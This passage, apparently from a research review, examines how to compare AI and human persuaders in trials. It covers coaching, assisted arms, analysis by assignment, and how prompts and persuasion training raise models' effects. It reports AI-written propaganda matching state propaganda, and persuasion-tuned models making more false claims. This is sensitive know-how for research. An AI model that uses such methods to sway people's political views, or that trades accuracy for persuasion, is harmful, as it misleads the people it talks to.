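The uncoached debaters took part in the first experiment and the coached ones in the second, so this was a before-and-after comparison. Thirteen fewer debaters took part the second time, and those who did already had more experience of the task. The gap to the AI narrowed by 1.9 pp, more than the debaters' own estimated gain, so some of the narrowing probably reflects other differences between the experiments. Giving the tool to a random half of the debaters would have been a cleaner test, but with so few debaters the result would have been rather imprecise.

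Coaching barely changed how much the debaters could write. Their average message grew from 54 words to 59, and the average wait for each message grew from 95 seconds to 110. The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. Debaters who had studied the AI's best replies still had to type their own, and the coached debaters matched only a version of the AI that the team had slowed down and restricted to messages of human length.

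### Looking for an individual who beats the model

Class averages could conceal a few brilliant persuaders, and a campaign that could find them would care about them much more than about the average. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore estimated an effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments. None of the 318 estimates exceeded the AI's effect, which was 13.9 pp across those experiments. (The number of people is smaller, at around 275, because the coached debaters count twice, once before coaching and once after.)

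Such estimates are imprecise because the uncoached debaters held only about 18 conversations each. If individual changes in rating have a standard deviation of 20 points, as in the road-pricing example, the average of 18 conversations has a standard error of 4.7 points. Ranking the debaters by their raw averages would probably make one or two look exceptional when they had only been lucky with their partners.

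To deal with this, the team fitted a model that separates luck from *between-persuader variation*, meaning how much persuaders in one class truly differ. This variation was small, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 pp when pooled across classes. It was too small to detect among the elite debaters, so the team used the pooled figure for them as a more cautious assumption. With that spread, a debater would have to be more than eight standard deviations above the average debater to match the AI.

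The 318 defeats are therefore less independent than they first appear. Estimates from this kind of model normally stay close to the class average when each person has few conversations, so if that average is well below the AI's and the members of the class barely differ, the model will not estimate that anyone beats the AI. The result is good evidence against a hidden group of exceptional persuaders in this sample, but much weaker evidence about people outside it. The team accepts that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better.

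An earlier comparison did find individuals ahead of a model. *This House Debates AI*, a study intended to improve on the weak human baselines of previous work, matched 20 experienced debaters against Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 100 written debates. Five raters judged each debate. The model's win rate was 51.2%, and five people had higher average scores, which placed it sixth out of 21. Each person had only about five debates, so luck could have strongly affected the rankings. The raters scored how well each side argued, and nobody measured whether the raters changed their own minds. Llama 3.1 is also much older than the models in the 2026 trial.

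### Keeping the unassisted arm free of AI

A human arm is only a baseline for AI if its members don't use AI themselves. People working from home can easily open a chatbot, and a £1,000 prize for being persuasive gives them more reason to. At a minimum, a trial needs a written rule that defines what counts as AI help and when the rule applies, and that makes any bonus conditional on following it.

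Software can partly enforce this. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting for everyone on their platform, and human persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply, so they had to compose each message during the conversation. This stops people from pasting in a chatbot's answer, but they can still read one off a phone and type it out.

Competitive debating has the same problem. The former debater describes contestants caught using ChatGPT on their phones during preparation time, and children reciting obvious AI phrases word for word. Two regional championships banned electronic devices during all rounds this year, a rule that officials can enforce by collecting phones at the door. A research team can't do that when its persuaders are in a hundred homes.

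Remote trials need indirect checks instead. A team can record how each message was typed, since people pause and make corrections when composing but tend to type steadily when copying from another screen. It can search for long passages that closely match popular chatbots' output on the same issue. It can also ask persuaders afterwards whether they used AI, and promise that an honest answer won't affect their pay. None of these checks is conclusive alone. In the Hackenburg trial, persuaders averaged 54 words in 95 seconds, or about 34 words a minute, and their messages were less than a fifth as long as the AI's. These averages give some reassurance that persuaders weren't copying wholesale, but they wouldn't reveal an occasional borrowed sentence.

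Preparation is more difficult to police, and it isn't obvious that a team should try. The same essay describes a debater who prepared for the world championships with notes written entirely by a chatbot and read some of them aloud in a round. A persuader with a week's notice could likewise learn a chatbot's arguments and type them from memory without breaking any rule about the conversation itself. If the team forbids this, the baseline is people as they worked before chatbots existed. Allowing it is closer to how many people prepare now, but mixes some of the model's contribution into the human arm, as with the coached debaters, who wrote every message themselves but had trained with an AI tool. Either choice can be reasonable if the team makes it beforehand and reports it.

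Cheating and the safeguards against it probably bias the measured difference between AI and human persuaders in opposite directions. Secret use of AI makes the human arm more like the model arm, which should usually shrink the difference. The safeguards can make human persuaders worse than they would be at work, which inflates it. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that disabling pasting may have slowed their persuaders compared with settings where people can paste in prepared answers. The ban on typing while waiting also slows persuaders, because they can't draft their next point while the other person is writing. These handicaps are a problem because the AI's advantage seems to come largely from how much it can write in the time available.

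As a compromise, a trial could let persuaders write a stock of paragraphs in advance, under supervision, and paste only from that stock. Giving this option to a random half of the persuaders would also measure how much the typing rules handicap them. These rules probably account for some of AI's published leads over human experts, but how much will remain unknown until someone runs such a trial.

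### Are these people working at their best?

Canvassers normally talk to people on doorsteps, debaters speak to a room, and a lot of everyday persuasion happens between people who know each other. In the trial, all the human persuaders talked to strangers by text chat. A sceptic could accept all its figures and still object that it tested experts at something they aren't expert in.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, adds that the format removes the hardest part of a canvasser's job, which is getting people to listen before they close the door. Study participants have signed up and agreed to pay attention, a setting he calls "easy-mode persuasion". If a canvasser's 10,000 conversations have mainly taught them how to start one, that skill doesn't help them in the study.

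Hackenburg and colleagues concede that the AI's advantage over strangers may not extend to persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts, and they limit their conclusion to text-based conversation. But they doubt that voices and faces would make a large difference. In their reply they cite one study in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text for political messages, and another in which adding high-quality, nonjudgmental listening to video conversations made them no more persuasive.

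This is a fair reply to the idea that human warmth would let the experts match the AI, but it's a less convincing defence of having them type. People speak several times faster than the 34 words a minute that the debaters typed, and the team attributes the AI's lead to the amount of information it delivers. In a spoken trial, the humans could deliver more information, while an AI that had to talk at a normal pace would lose much of its speed. If the team's explanation is right, the gap might well be smaller in speech, and the two studies they cite don't test that.

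### An earlier comparison with political consultants

Similar doubts apply to the first direct comparison of a language model with professional political persuaders, which is now mainly of historical interest. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, used GPT-4 and collected their data in late 2023. The 4,955 American participants either read one short written message on each of three issues, with no conversation, or answered the questions without reading any messages, as a control group.

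Eight consultants at US political consulting firms wrote the 18 human messages. Each was given the same instruction as GPT-4, which was to write a message of under 200 words persuading a reader to agree with a given statement. The statements took both sides of three questions: whether vaccine mandates are a good response to pandemics, whether US elections are rigged, and whether deportation is a good solution to illegal immigration.

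On average, GPT-4 beat the consultants by 3.0 percentage points when arguing for the statements and 2.4 when arguing against them, but nearly all of the advantage came from one side of politics. These figures are for GPT-4 with plain instructions, a comparison the team had not preregistered. In other arms, GPT-4 wrote in the style of a Democrat or a Republican, which made little difference overall.

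| Message | GPT-4's lead over the consultants (pp) |
|---|---|
| Elections are rigged | 4.1 |
| Deportations are a good solution | 3.4 |
| Vaccine mandates are not a good response | 6.3 |
| Elections are not rigged | 0.9 |
| Deportations are not a good solution | −0.1 |
| Vaccine mandates are a good response | 1.5 |

GPT-4's lead was statistically significant on each of the first three positions, which are associated with the American right, though the lead on deportations was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. None of the differences was significant on the last three, which are associated with the left. All eight consultants were Democrats, because the team had struggled to recruit conservatives.

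The consultants may have put less effort into messages they disagreed with. The team found that the right-leaning messages were about as long as the left-leaning ones, but length is a crude measure of effort. The consultants may instead have been worse at arguing for things they didn't believe. With three human messages for each position, one or two poor ones could also change the result noticeably. A reader who saw only the overall average would conclude that GPT-4 was better than political professionals, but the data fit equally well with GPT-4 being about as good as Democratic consultants writing for their own side.

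The team also doubted that the task showed the consultants at their best. Professionals may be more used to writing slogans, speeches and debate rebuttals than messages of 8 to 12 sentences, and they may spend weeks or months working in groups on the kind of material that these eight wrote alone. In the 2026 trial, the experts had practice and a choice of issues, which removes some of these concerns, but each still worked alone and wrote every message from scratch while someone waited.

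## Giving human persuaders a model to work with

The debaters and canvassers in the Hackenburg trial wrote every message alone. An assisted arm would give similar people a model to work with, and the result would depend heavily on how much of the work the model did. The table lists five forms of help, starting with the one that leaves the most work to the person.

| Form of help | What the model does | What the persuasion delta measures |
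|---|---|---|
| Research beforehand | Supplies arguments or practice before the conversation | What persuaders learned and can use from memory |
| Live suggestions | Proposes points or replies during the conversation | Whether persuaders can judge and use advice while somebody waits |
| Rewriting | Rewords a message the persuader has written | The value of better wording for the same content |
| Choosing among drafts | Writes several messages, from which the persuader picks one | The model's writing plus the persuader's judgement of what will work |
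| Approving a finished text | Writes one message, which the persuader can edit or accept | Mostly the model's writing, with the persuader as a check |

The effect of one form of assistance is weak evidence about the effects of others. For example, the result of coaching the debaters beforehand doesn't show what they would have gained from suggestions during the conversation.

Small details of the software can turn one form of assistance into another. The AI in that trial lost its lead over the coached debaters when the team limited it to human typing speed and message length. A persuader who has to retype each suggestion is under the same limits, while one who can send it with a click avoids them but comes close to approving finished text. Two trials of "live suggestions" could therefore get quite different results because only one had a send button.

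Whatever form the assistance takes, the trial has to measure its effect on the persuadee. *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?* (2025) randomly assigned 267 people to prepare with a specialised AI coach, with ChatGPT or with a handbook, and studied how psychologically ready they were to negotiate. Readiness is not a measure of persuasion, since people may feel readier without becoming any more convincing to their boss.

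### The same writers, with and without a model

The study by Röttger and colleagues comes closest to the strict form of a paired baseline, because each writer supplied both an unassisted text and an assisted one. In the main study, 1,501 UK adults each gave their opinion on three political propositions from a pool of 100. For each, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons as bullet points, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a paragraph for the writer to edit, based on the rating, the bullet points or the writer's own paragraph.

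About ten readers then rated each paragraph without knowing who had written it. They judged the text and its author on 29 attributes, such as how clear the writing was and how confident the writer seemed. On scales of 0 to 100, they rated the AI-assisted paragraphs 23.4 points more informative and 9.5 points clearer, and their writers 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme. The team calls these differences *distortions* because the same person holds the same opinion in both versions.

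The persuasion study followed in June 2026. It used only pairs of paragraphs in which the model had worked from bullet points, and excluded any pair whose writer had preferred their own version. From the rest, the team selected the 200 pairs with the most distortion and the 200 with the least. Each of 7,996 new readers saw five paragraphs on different propositions: a human and an AI-assisted paragraph from the high-distortion pairs, one of each from the low-distortion pairs, and an off-topic control on a subject such as coral reefs or lighthouses. Readers rated their agreement with each proposition before and after reading, and the team counted movement towards the paragraph's position as persuasion.

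The overall advantage of 1.41 points for the AI-assisted paragraphs came almost entirely from the high-distortion pairs, where it was 2.87 points. Röttger and colleagues plot the 95% intervals in a figure, but the p-values, both below .001, also limit how wide the intervals can be. The interval around 1.41 can run from about 0.6 to 2.3 at most, and the one around 2.87 from about 1.2 to 4.6. The overall advantage is therefore real but small, and quite possibly under a point.

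The figure of 1.41 averages the two extremes and omits the pairs in between, so it may not be the advantage for a typical pair. The figure of 2.87 is also hard to interpret, because Röttger and colleagues selected the high-distortion pairs and didn't assign distortion at random. They conclude that persuasion follows specifically from AI that distorts, but the model changed impressions most where the writer's own paragraph was weak. Writers at the 10th percentile of apparent confidence without the model gained 18.3 points with it, while those at the 90th gained 2.6. The high-distortion pairs therefore probably contain many poor human paragraphs, which would be easy to beat whether or not distortion persuades anybody.

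### Assistance or substitution?

Writers edited 23% of the model's paragraphs and made only small changes to those. The median similarity between the original and edited versions was 0.96, where 1 means identical.

The writers supplied the reasons, but these seem to have made little difference to how the text came across. Across the 20 attributes rated from 0 to 100, the average distortion was 10.2 points when the model had the writer's bullet points and 10.5 when it had only their agreement rating. It was 6.0 points when the model was asked to improve the writer's full paragraph and 4.8 when it was asked to rewrite it. The persuasion study used only the bullet-point version, so its result is closer to a comparison between a model and a human than the word "assistance" suggests. Having the model rewrite full paragraphs would probably have changed the text less, and might have had a smaller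 effect on persuasion.

This doesn't make the result unrealistic. Writers strictly preferred the AI version in 63% of cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did. If people given a model mostly approve what it writes, a charity that buys one for its fundraisers will mostly get approved text, so it should want to know how that text's persuasiveness compares with that of text the fundraisers write unassisted. A trial of what people and models can achieve by working together needs a different design.

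Asking people to be more careful probably won't be enough. In a follow-up with 669 writers, the team warned some of them, for example, that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme, but the warnings had no reliable effect on how often people edited. Röttger and colleagues suggest that people may edit more when the personal or professional stakes are higher, so a bonus for persuading might work better than a warning. Researchers could also require persuaders to write the opening message themselves, or give the model only their finished drafts.

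### Earlier studies of choosing and editing

Before live trials became common, a few studies had a person select or improve a model's text. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, with data collected in late 2022. Americans read a message in favour of a smoking ban in public places or an assault weapons ban. A person had written the message, a model had written it, or a person had picked it from five drafts by the model. To motivate the human writers, the study offered $100 to the most persuasive.

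The table shows how much each kind of message changed support for the policy compared with a neutral text, in points on a 0 to 100 scale, with 95% confidence intervals. The last column shows the persuasion delta for choosing among drafts.

| Policy | Human-written | Model-written | Picked from five drafts | Picked − human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking ban | 3.36 (1.67 to 5.05) | 3.62 (1.92 to 5.32) | 5.04 (3.26 to 6.82) | 1.68 (−0.26 to 3.62) |
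| Assault weapons ban | 2.35 (1.23 to 3.47) | 1.81 (0.69 to 2.93) | 2.35 (1.23 to 3.46) | 0.01 (−1.20 to 1.23) |

Pooling both policies gives a difference of 0.56 points between picked messages and those people wrote themselves (−0.94 to 2.06), so it's unclear whether choosing among drafts beats writing one's own message. The picked messages did 0.94 points better than the model's unselected ones (−0.01 to 1.88), just short of statistical significance. A small benefit from choosing is plausible, but it can't be large unless the drafts differ a lot in persuasiveness and people can tell which are best. Bai and colleagues cite research suggesting that laypeople aren't very good at judging which messages will persuade.

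In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) compared articles written by GPT-3 with six real propaganda articles, probably from Iranian or Russian state-aligned campaigns. In December 2021, they asked 8,221 Americans whether they agreed with each article's main claim. One claim was that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the US–Mexico border wall. GPT-3 wrote three articles on each topic. In some conditions, a person had improved the prompt, discarded articles that failed to make the claim (two of the 18), or both.

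| What people read | Share agreeing with the claim | Difference from the original propaganda (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| No article on the topic | 24.4% | −23.0 |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% | 0 |
| GPT-3, no human help | 43.5% | −3.9 |
| GPT-3, off-message articles discarded | 45.6% | −1.8 |
| GPT-3, improved prompt | 46.4% | −1.0 |
| GPT-3, improved prompt and best of three articles | 52.7% | +5.3 |

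GPT-3 beat the original propaganda only in the last row, and that result is too optimistic. The "best" article on each topic was the one that scored highest in the survey, and a propagandist choosing beforehand wouldn't have those scores. Luck also helps an article score highest. If 400 people read each article, chance alone would put the top-scoring of three equally persuasive articles about 2 points above their average. That could explain roughly a third of the 6.3-point gain over the improved prompt without selection.

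The improved prompt also gave GPT-3 an advantage, because it included the exact sentence that the survey later asked people about. The original propagandists had never seen that sentence. Goldstein and colleagues recognise that their procedure might favour GPT-3, and they found that its articles did at least as well as the originals on credibility and writing style. A new trial with live persuaders should avoid this advantage by giving every arm the same brief in the same words.

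### Help during a live conversation

There is little evidence on how well models assist human persuaders during live conversations. No published trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared persuaders who used a model in this way with persuaders who worked alone on how far they changed people's minds. The survey by Noels and colleagues, which covers work up to October 2025, classes models as superhuman, on par with humans or inferior to them, and has no category for humans who use a model.

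An older experiment gave people a model to work with, but for a purpose other than persuasion. In October 2022, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (*Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, 2023) paired 1,574 Americans with somebody who disagreed with them about gun laws. In randomly selected chats, one partner had a GPT-3-based assistant. On every other turn, it intercepted their message and offered three alternatives: one that restated the other person's point, one that acknowledged their view as legitimate, and one that was simply more polite. The user could send any of these, edit them or keep the original.

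Users accepted two-thirds of the 2,742 suggestions. When at least one suggestion had appeared, their partners rated the conversation about 4 percentage points better than people in ordinary chats did, and were about 2.5 points more willing to respect their opponents' right to a view. Neither side changed its position on guns more than people in ordinary chats did. The assistant was meant to change a message's tone but not its position, so this result isn't evidence that live suggestions fail to persuade. But the experiment shows that ordinary people will accept wording from a model, even one as old as GPT-3, in the middle of an argument.

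The nearest recent trial, *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), concerns bargaining. In groups of three, 243 people traded coloured chips over three games, with a different kind of AI help in each. An "advisor" proposed a move, a "coach" commented on the player's own proposal, and a "delegate" played for them. All three used the same model, which outperformed human traders when it played every seat. Players could ignore the help on any turn.

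The advisor was the favourite of 44% of players, and only 19% preferred the delegate, but the groups' total gains rose significantly only when they had the delegate. The model's proposals were better than the players' own in all three games. But players with the advisor or the coach often changed or ignored them, and their trades became more like those people make without help. If persuaders behave similarly, a model could easily beat humans on its own and still do little for the people who use it. They may not, because a bad trade causes a measurable loss, whereas a persuader may have good reasons to reject a reply that doesn't sound like them.

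Help from a model can also slow people down. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) studied customer service agents at the Chinese company Alibaba who could use a model during live chats. Using it made the lowest-ranked fifth of agents respond about 12% faster and the top fifth about 9% slower. Customer service isn't persuasion either, but the pattern suggests a delta measured with random online workers might not hold for champion debaters, and could even have the opposite sign.

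Some trials of "human plus AI" don't have an assisted arm in this sense. In one of the online retail experiments in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025), a chatbot answered customers first and passed unresolved questions to human staff, but it didn't help the staff write their replies. Sales were 11.5% higher than with human staff alone, though the share of customers who bought something didn't change significantly.

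### The same persuaders twice, or separate groups

A team with 60 persuaders can have each of them work both with and without the model, or give the model to 30 and compare them with the other 30. The first design removes differences in skill between the groups and makes the estimate more precise, but what happens in one condition can affect how persuaders perform in the next.

Practice and tiredness are the simpler problem. If everyone works alone first, they may do better with the model just because they have warmed up, or worse because they are tired. Randomising the order of conditions for each persuader spreads these effects evenly.

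Randomizing the order of conditions doesn't solve the problem of learning, because persuaders can't forget what the model showed them. Suppose persuaders move people by 7 pp alone and 9 pp with the model, but those who have already used the model reach 8 pp alone because they reuse its best arguments. If half of them start with the model, the unassisted conversations average 7.5 pp and the measured difference shrinks from 2 pp to 1.5 pp. Changing the issue between conditions would make it harder to reuse the model's facts, but persuaders could still keep habits they learned from it, such as giving more evidence in each message.

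Röttger and colleagues avoided this by having writers always compose their own paragraph first, so they could not borrow from the model in their unassisted text. The fixed order probably did little harm, since the model wrote most of the second paragraph and the writer's practice from the first would have made little difference. A fixed order would be riskier in a live trial, where persuaders improve or tire over an afternoon. Zhu and colleagues used a random order, but every game included some form of AI. Their design therefore compares the forms of help on the same people, but comparing them with unassisted play requires data from other people.

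A combination of the two designs seems better for live persuasion. Every persuader first holds some conversations alone, then a random half get the model while the rest continue without it. If practice raises the unassisted group from 7 to 7.5 pp and the assisted group reaches 9.5 pp, comparing the groups in the second stage gives the correct delta of 2 pp. Nobody has to persuade unassisted after using the model, and the team can use the first stage to adjust for each persuader's initial skill. However, this design takes more of the persuaders' time.

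The groups with and without the model must also stay separate. If canvassers share an office, those with the model may pass its arguments on to colleagues who don't have it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends matching the unit of randomisation to the way people influence each other, which here would mean randomising whole offices.

### People who ignore the model

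Some persuaders in an assisted arm will barely use the model. Dropping them from the analysis can badly distort the result, even though they received little of the help that the trial is testing.

Suppose half of the persuaders are strong and move people by 10 percentage points without the model, while the other half are weak and move them by 4. The unassisted arm then averages 7 points. The model adds 4 points for anyone who uses it, but only half of the persuaders in the assisted arm use it.

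| Who uses the model | Average of the whole assisted arm | Delta, whole arm | Delta, users only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the weak persuaders | (10 + 8) ÷ 2 = 9 pp | 2 pp | 8 − 7 = 1 pp |
| Only the strong persuaders | (14 + 4) ÷ 2 = 9 pp | 2 pp | 14 − 7 = 7 pp |

The delta for users alone is wrong in both rows because it compares a self-selected half of one arm with the whole of the other. *Analysis by assignment* (intention-to-treat analysis) keeps everyone in the arm to which they were randomly assigned, whether or not they used the model. It gives 2 pp in both rows, which is the correct effect of an organisation giving its persuaders a model.

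The same rule applies to persuadees who don't take part fully. *Selling in the Wild* (2026), a trial of an AI sales agent against human chat staff on 20 websites, calls the difference between the assigned groups "unbiased but diluted" because it includes visitors who never open the chat. It therefore also reports the share of visitors in each arm who open the chat.

*Uptake*, the share of people who use the help, also lets a team estimate how much the model helps those who use it:

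effect on users = delta by assignment ÷ difference in uptake between the arms

In the example, this is 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4 pp, the true figure. The formula uses the difference in uptake because some people in the unassisted arm may secretly use a chatbot. If 10% of them do, that arm's average rises to 7.4 pp and the delta falls to 1.6 pp, but the difference in uptake also falls to 0.4, so the result is still 4 pp. This kind of adjustment raised Zhu and colleagues' estimate of players' gain from the delegate to about 1.5 times the estimate by assignment, though they call the gain only suggestive.

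The formula assumes that access to the model makes no difference to people who don't use it. Live suggestions could easily make that assumption false. A persuader who spends 20 seconds reading a suggestion and then rejects it counts as a non-user, but may have lost the other person's attention during the delay.

Selecting writers who liked the help causes a similar problem to selecting those who used it. The persuasion study by Röttger and colleagues excluded pairs whose writers preferred their own paragraph, reasoning, reasonably, that they wouldn't have sent the AI version. But an analysis by assignment would include these writers and count their gain from the model as zero. In the main study, writers preferred their own version in 15.7% of cases, preferred the AI version in 63.0%, and were indifferent in the rest. If the same shares applied in the persuasion study, offering the model would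 have raised persuasion by roughly 0.9 to 1.2 points instead of 1.41, depending on which version the indifferent writers sent.

The share of suggestions accepted doesn't show how many suggestions people received. In the gun-policy chats, users accepted two-thirds of the suggestions they saw, but only 44% of participants were in chats that ran to the full intended length, which in assisted chats meant four suggestions. Argyle and colleagues reported results for everyone by assignment, and then for chats long enough to include at least one, two, three or four suggestions, each compared with unassisted chats of the same length. The comparisons by length are fair only if the suggestions didn't affect who stayed. Several tests supported this assumption, but it may fail in a trial where the suggestions make persuaders pushier and the other person leaves.

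Persuaders can also change how much they use the model partway through a task. In *Ronaldo's a poser!* (2025), a study of people who used ChatGPT while arguing in an online forum, some participants relied on it less after a new person joined the debate. It's therefore worth recording, for every message, whether the persuader saw a suggestion, whether they sent it, and how much they changed it first. A team that finds a delta near zero can then tell whether the suggestions didn't help or hardly anyone sent them.

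## Building the model arms: prompted systems and fine-tuned models

A persuasion delta depends on how well the team set up its model as well as on which humans it recruited. A model may be clearly less persuasive with a one-line instruction than with a good one, in which case a team that uses only the one-line instruction will understate what the model can do.

The two kinds of model arm represent different users. A generic scaffold represents what an ordinary person or a small campaign could set up in an afternoon, using a *prompt* (the written instructions a model receives) and perhaps a web search or a second model to check drafts. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), for example, the chatbot arm used Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4, each with one of two prompts. A fine-tuned arm represents an actor, such as a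 state influence operation or a large advertising firm, that also has records of past persuasion attempts and the staff and computers to train a model on them.

### Why both arms should start from the same model

If the fine-tuned arm uses model B and the generic arm uses model A, their difference has two parts:

trained B − generic A = (trained B − generic B) + (generic B − generic A)

Only the first bracket is the effect of the training, and the other can be larger. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a small Llama model from Meta moved people by 5.93 pp without persuasion training and 8.97 pp with it, so training added 3.0 pp. OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.5 moved them by 11.44 pp without persuasion training, 5.5 pp more than the small model did without it. A trial that compared only the trained Llama model with GPT-4.5 would therefore make training appear to reduce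 persuasion by 2.5 pp.

This problem is easy to run into because outsiders often can't retrain the best commercial models. A team may instead train an open model, whose files anyone can download, and compare it with the best commercial one. The remedy is to add an arm that uses the same open model without the persuasion training.

Models with the same product name can also differ in persuasiveness. In the same study, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 pp more persuasive than the August 2024 version (95% CI 2.91 to 4.09). The team believes the two were equal in scale and differed only in OpenAI's post-training.

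### The largest experiment on prompts and training

Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and their colleagues ran the three experiments behind *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* between December 2024 and May 2025, and published them in *Science*. They report 76,977 participants, but some people took part more than once, so these were 42,357 different people, all UK adults. The participants talked with 19 models about 707 political stances, such as reaching net zero emissions by 2050 even if living costs rise. They rated their support from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of 2 to 10 turns. Nearly all the control group chatted with a model about something non-political, such as cats or working from home.

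The study had no arm with a human persuader, so it can't measure a persuasion delta, but it is the best evidence on how much a delta could depend on how the model is set up.

Every persuading model had the same goal, and the team randomly varied the strategy in its prompt. The table compares seven strategies with a basic prompt that simply told the model to be as persuasive as it could. (For all but the information and mixed strategies, the intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.)

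| Strategy | What the model was to rely on | Difference from basic prompt (pp) | 95% CI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Facts and evidence | +2.29 | 1.84 to 2.75 |
| Mixed | Whichever strategies seemed best | +1.37 | 0.92 to 1.81 |
| Debate | Many arguments and rebuttals | +1.26 | 0.81 to 1.71 |
| Norms | What other people think | +0.04 | −0.41 to 0.49 |
| Storytelling | Personal stories | −0.02 | −0.47 to 0.43 |
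| Moral reframing | The person's own values | −0.78 | −1.23 to −0.33 |
| Deep canvassing | Listening first, arguing later | −1.53 | −1.96 to −1.10 |

The best and worst strategies are 3.8 pp apart. In the 2026 trial with human experts, the AI's lead over elite debaters was 4.6 pp, so a poor choice of prompt could have hidden most of that lead. Human campaigners use deep canvassing, so a team might reasonably have picked it for a model too. Hackenburg and Tappin's team warns that the listening and storytelling strategies may be worse only when an AI uses them, perhaps because people find an AI less empathetic.

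The best prompt may also change with the model. In the first set of conversations, which included many small models, the debate prompt had the highest estimate (+1.97 pp, compared with +1.41 pp for the information prompt), though the intervals overlap. It's therefore safer to test several prompts on the model that the trial will use than to copy the best prompt from another study. Giving the model personal details about the participant had a smaller effect, adding 0.43 pp on average (0.22 to 0.64).

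#### What training added

The team tried two kinds of persuasion training. *Supervised fine-tuning* teaches a model to imitate examples, in this case conversations that had changed people's minds more than expected. *Reward modelling*, as the team used it, leaves the persuading model unchanged. A separate model, trained on earlier conversations, scores several possible replies for how persuasive they will probably be, and the participant sees the highest-scoring one. Building this system took tens of thousands of recorded conversations, so it represents a well-resourced actor, as a fine-tuned persuader does.

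The table gives each arm's effect relative to the control, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals. The Llama results come from the second experiment and the others from the third.

| Model | No persuasion training | Supervised | Reward model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, small (8B) | 5.93 (5.08–6.79) | 6.72 (5.87–7.56) | 8.97 (8.06–9.88) | 9.07 (8.19–9.96) |
| Llama 3.1, large (405B) | 7.64 (6.93–8.35) | 7.81 (7.10–8.52) | 9.76 (9.04–10.49) | 9.93 (9.20–10.66) |
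| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 8.62 (7.83–9.42) | – | 8.89 (8.10–9.69) | – |
| Grok-3 | 9.05 (7.92–10.18) | – | 9.66 (8.49–10.83) | – |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.51 (9.66–11.36) | – | 11.78 (10.91–12.65) | – |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 11.76 (10.92–12.61) | – | 12.74 (11.89–13.59) | – |

Across the two Llama models, the reward model added 2.32 pp (1.89 to 2.75), while supervised fine-tuning added 0.26 pp (−0.17 to 0.69). The supplement lists the eight prompts only for the arms without supervised fine-tuning, so the supervised arms may also have had different instructions. Any difference in instructions probably had little effect, because the eight prompts averaged only about 0.3 pp more than the basic one.

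For the commercial models, the reward model added 0.63 pp on average (0.21 to 1.05). The team suggests that these models write more uniform replies, which leaves less to choose between. The Llama models may also have been unusually unpersuasive before persuasion training. The team trained them for general conversation itself, whereas an ordinary user would more likely have Meta's finished chat version. If that version is more persuasive, the benefit of persuasion training over a realistic generic arm is smaller than the table's figures imply.

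In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg emphasises that very small, widely available models can be trained to match massive proprietary ones. In one experiment, the small trained Llama moved people by 8.97 pp, compared with 8.55 pp for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. GPT-4.5, however, moved people about 2.5 pp more than the trained Llama. An actor who can't use a commercial model, perhaps because its developer would block the account, could still get close to its persuasive effect by training a small model.

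#### What the 51% and 27% are percentages of

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports in its abstract that training increased persuasive effects by up to 51% and prompting by up to 27%. These percentages are relative to the effect of another model arm. They don't measure the share of people persuaded, points on the scale or the model's advantage over humans.

The 51% gain is from the most favourable case, the small Llama model with the reward model, where the effect rose from 5.93 to 8.97 percentage points, a difference of 3.0 points. The same method gave a gain of 28% for the large Llama and only 8% for the March 2025 GPT-4o. The 27% gain compares the information prompt, at 10.60 points, with the basic prompt, at 8.34, a difference of about 2.3 points.

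(The paper also gives the effect of GPT-4o's static message directly, as 6.1 pp. That is a better figure to use than the 7.2 pp implied by its percentages.)

A 51% increase could change the sign of a persuasion delta. Suppose that unassisted humans in the same experiment had moved people by 7 pp. The small Llama's delta would then have been −1.1 pp before training and +2.0 pp after it. A team that tested the model before training would have correctly reported that humans were more persuasive, and a team that tested it after training would have correctly reported that the model was.

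#### The loss of accuracy

The more persuasive set-ups tended to make more factual claims, and more of those claims were wrong. The team used a model with web search to rate 466,769 claims for accuracy. Its scores correlated well with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages (0.84, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The model rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not.

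With the information prompt, the share of accurate claims from the March 2025 GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62%. That version's share of accurate claims was also 12.5 pp lower than that of its less persuasive predecessor. The reward model reduced the Llama models' share of accurate claims by 2.2 pp (1.3 to 3.1), whereas supervised fine-tuning, which barely affected persuasion, raised it by 4.9 pp (4.0 to 5.8).

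The false claims may not have been what persuaded people. When the team told the large Llama model that it could make things up, its claims became slightly less accurate, but its effect on opinions fell by only 0.73 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The errors seem more like a by-product of pushing a model to produce as many facts as it can. They still matter for interpreting a trial, because a health charity couldn't responsibly use a chatbot that gets a third of its facts wrong, however persuasive it is.

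### Successive stages of training

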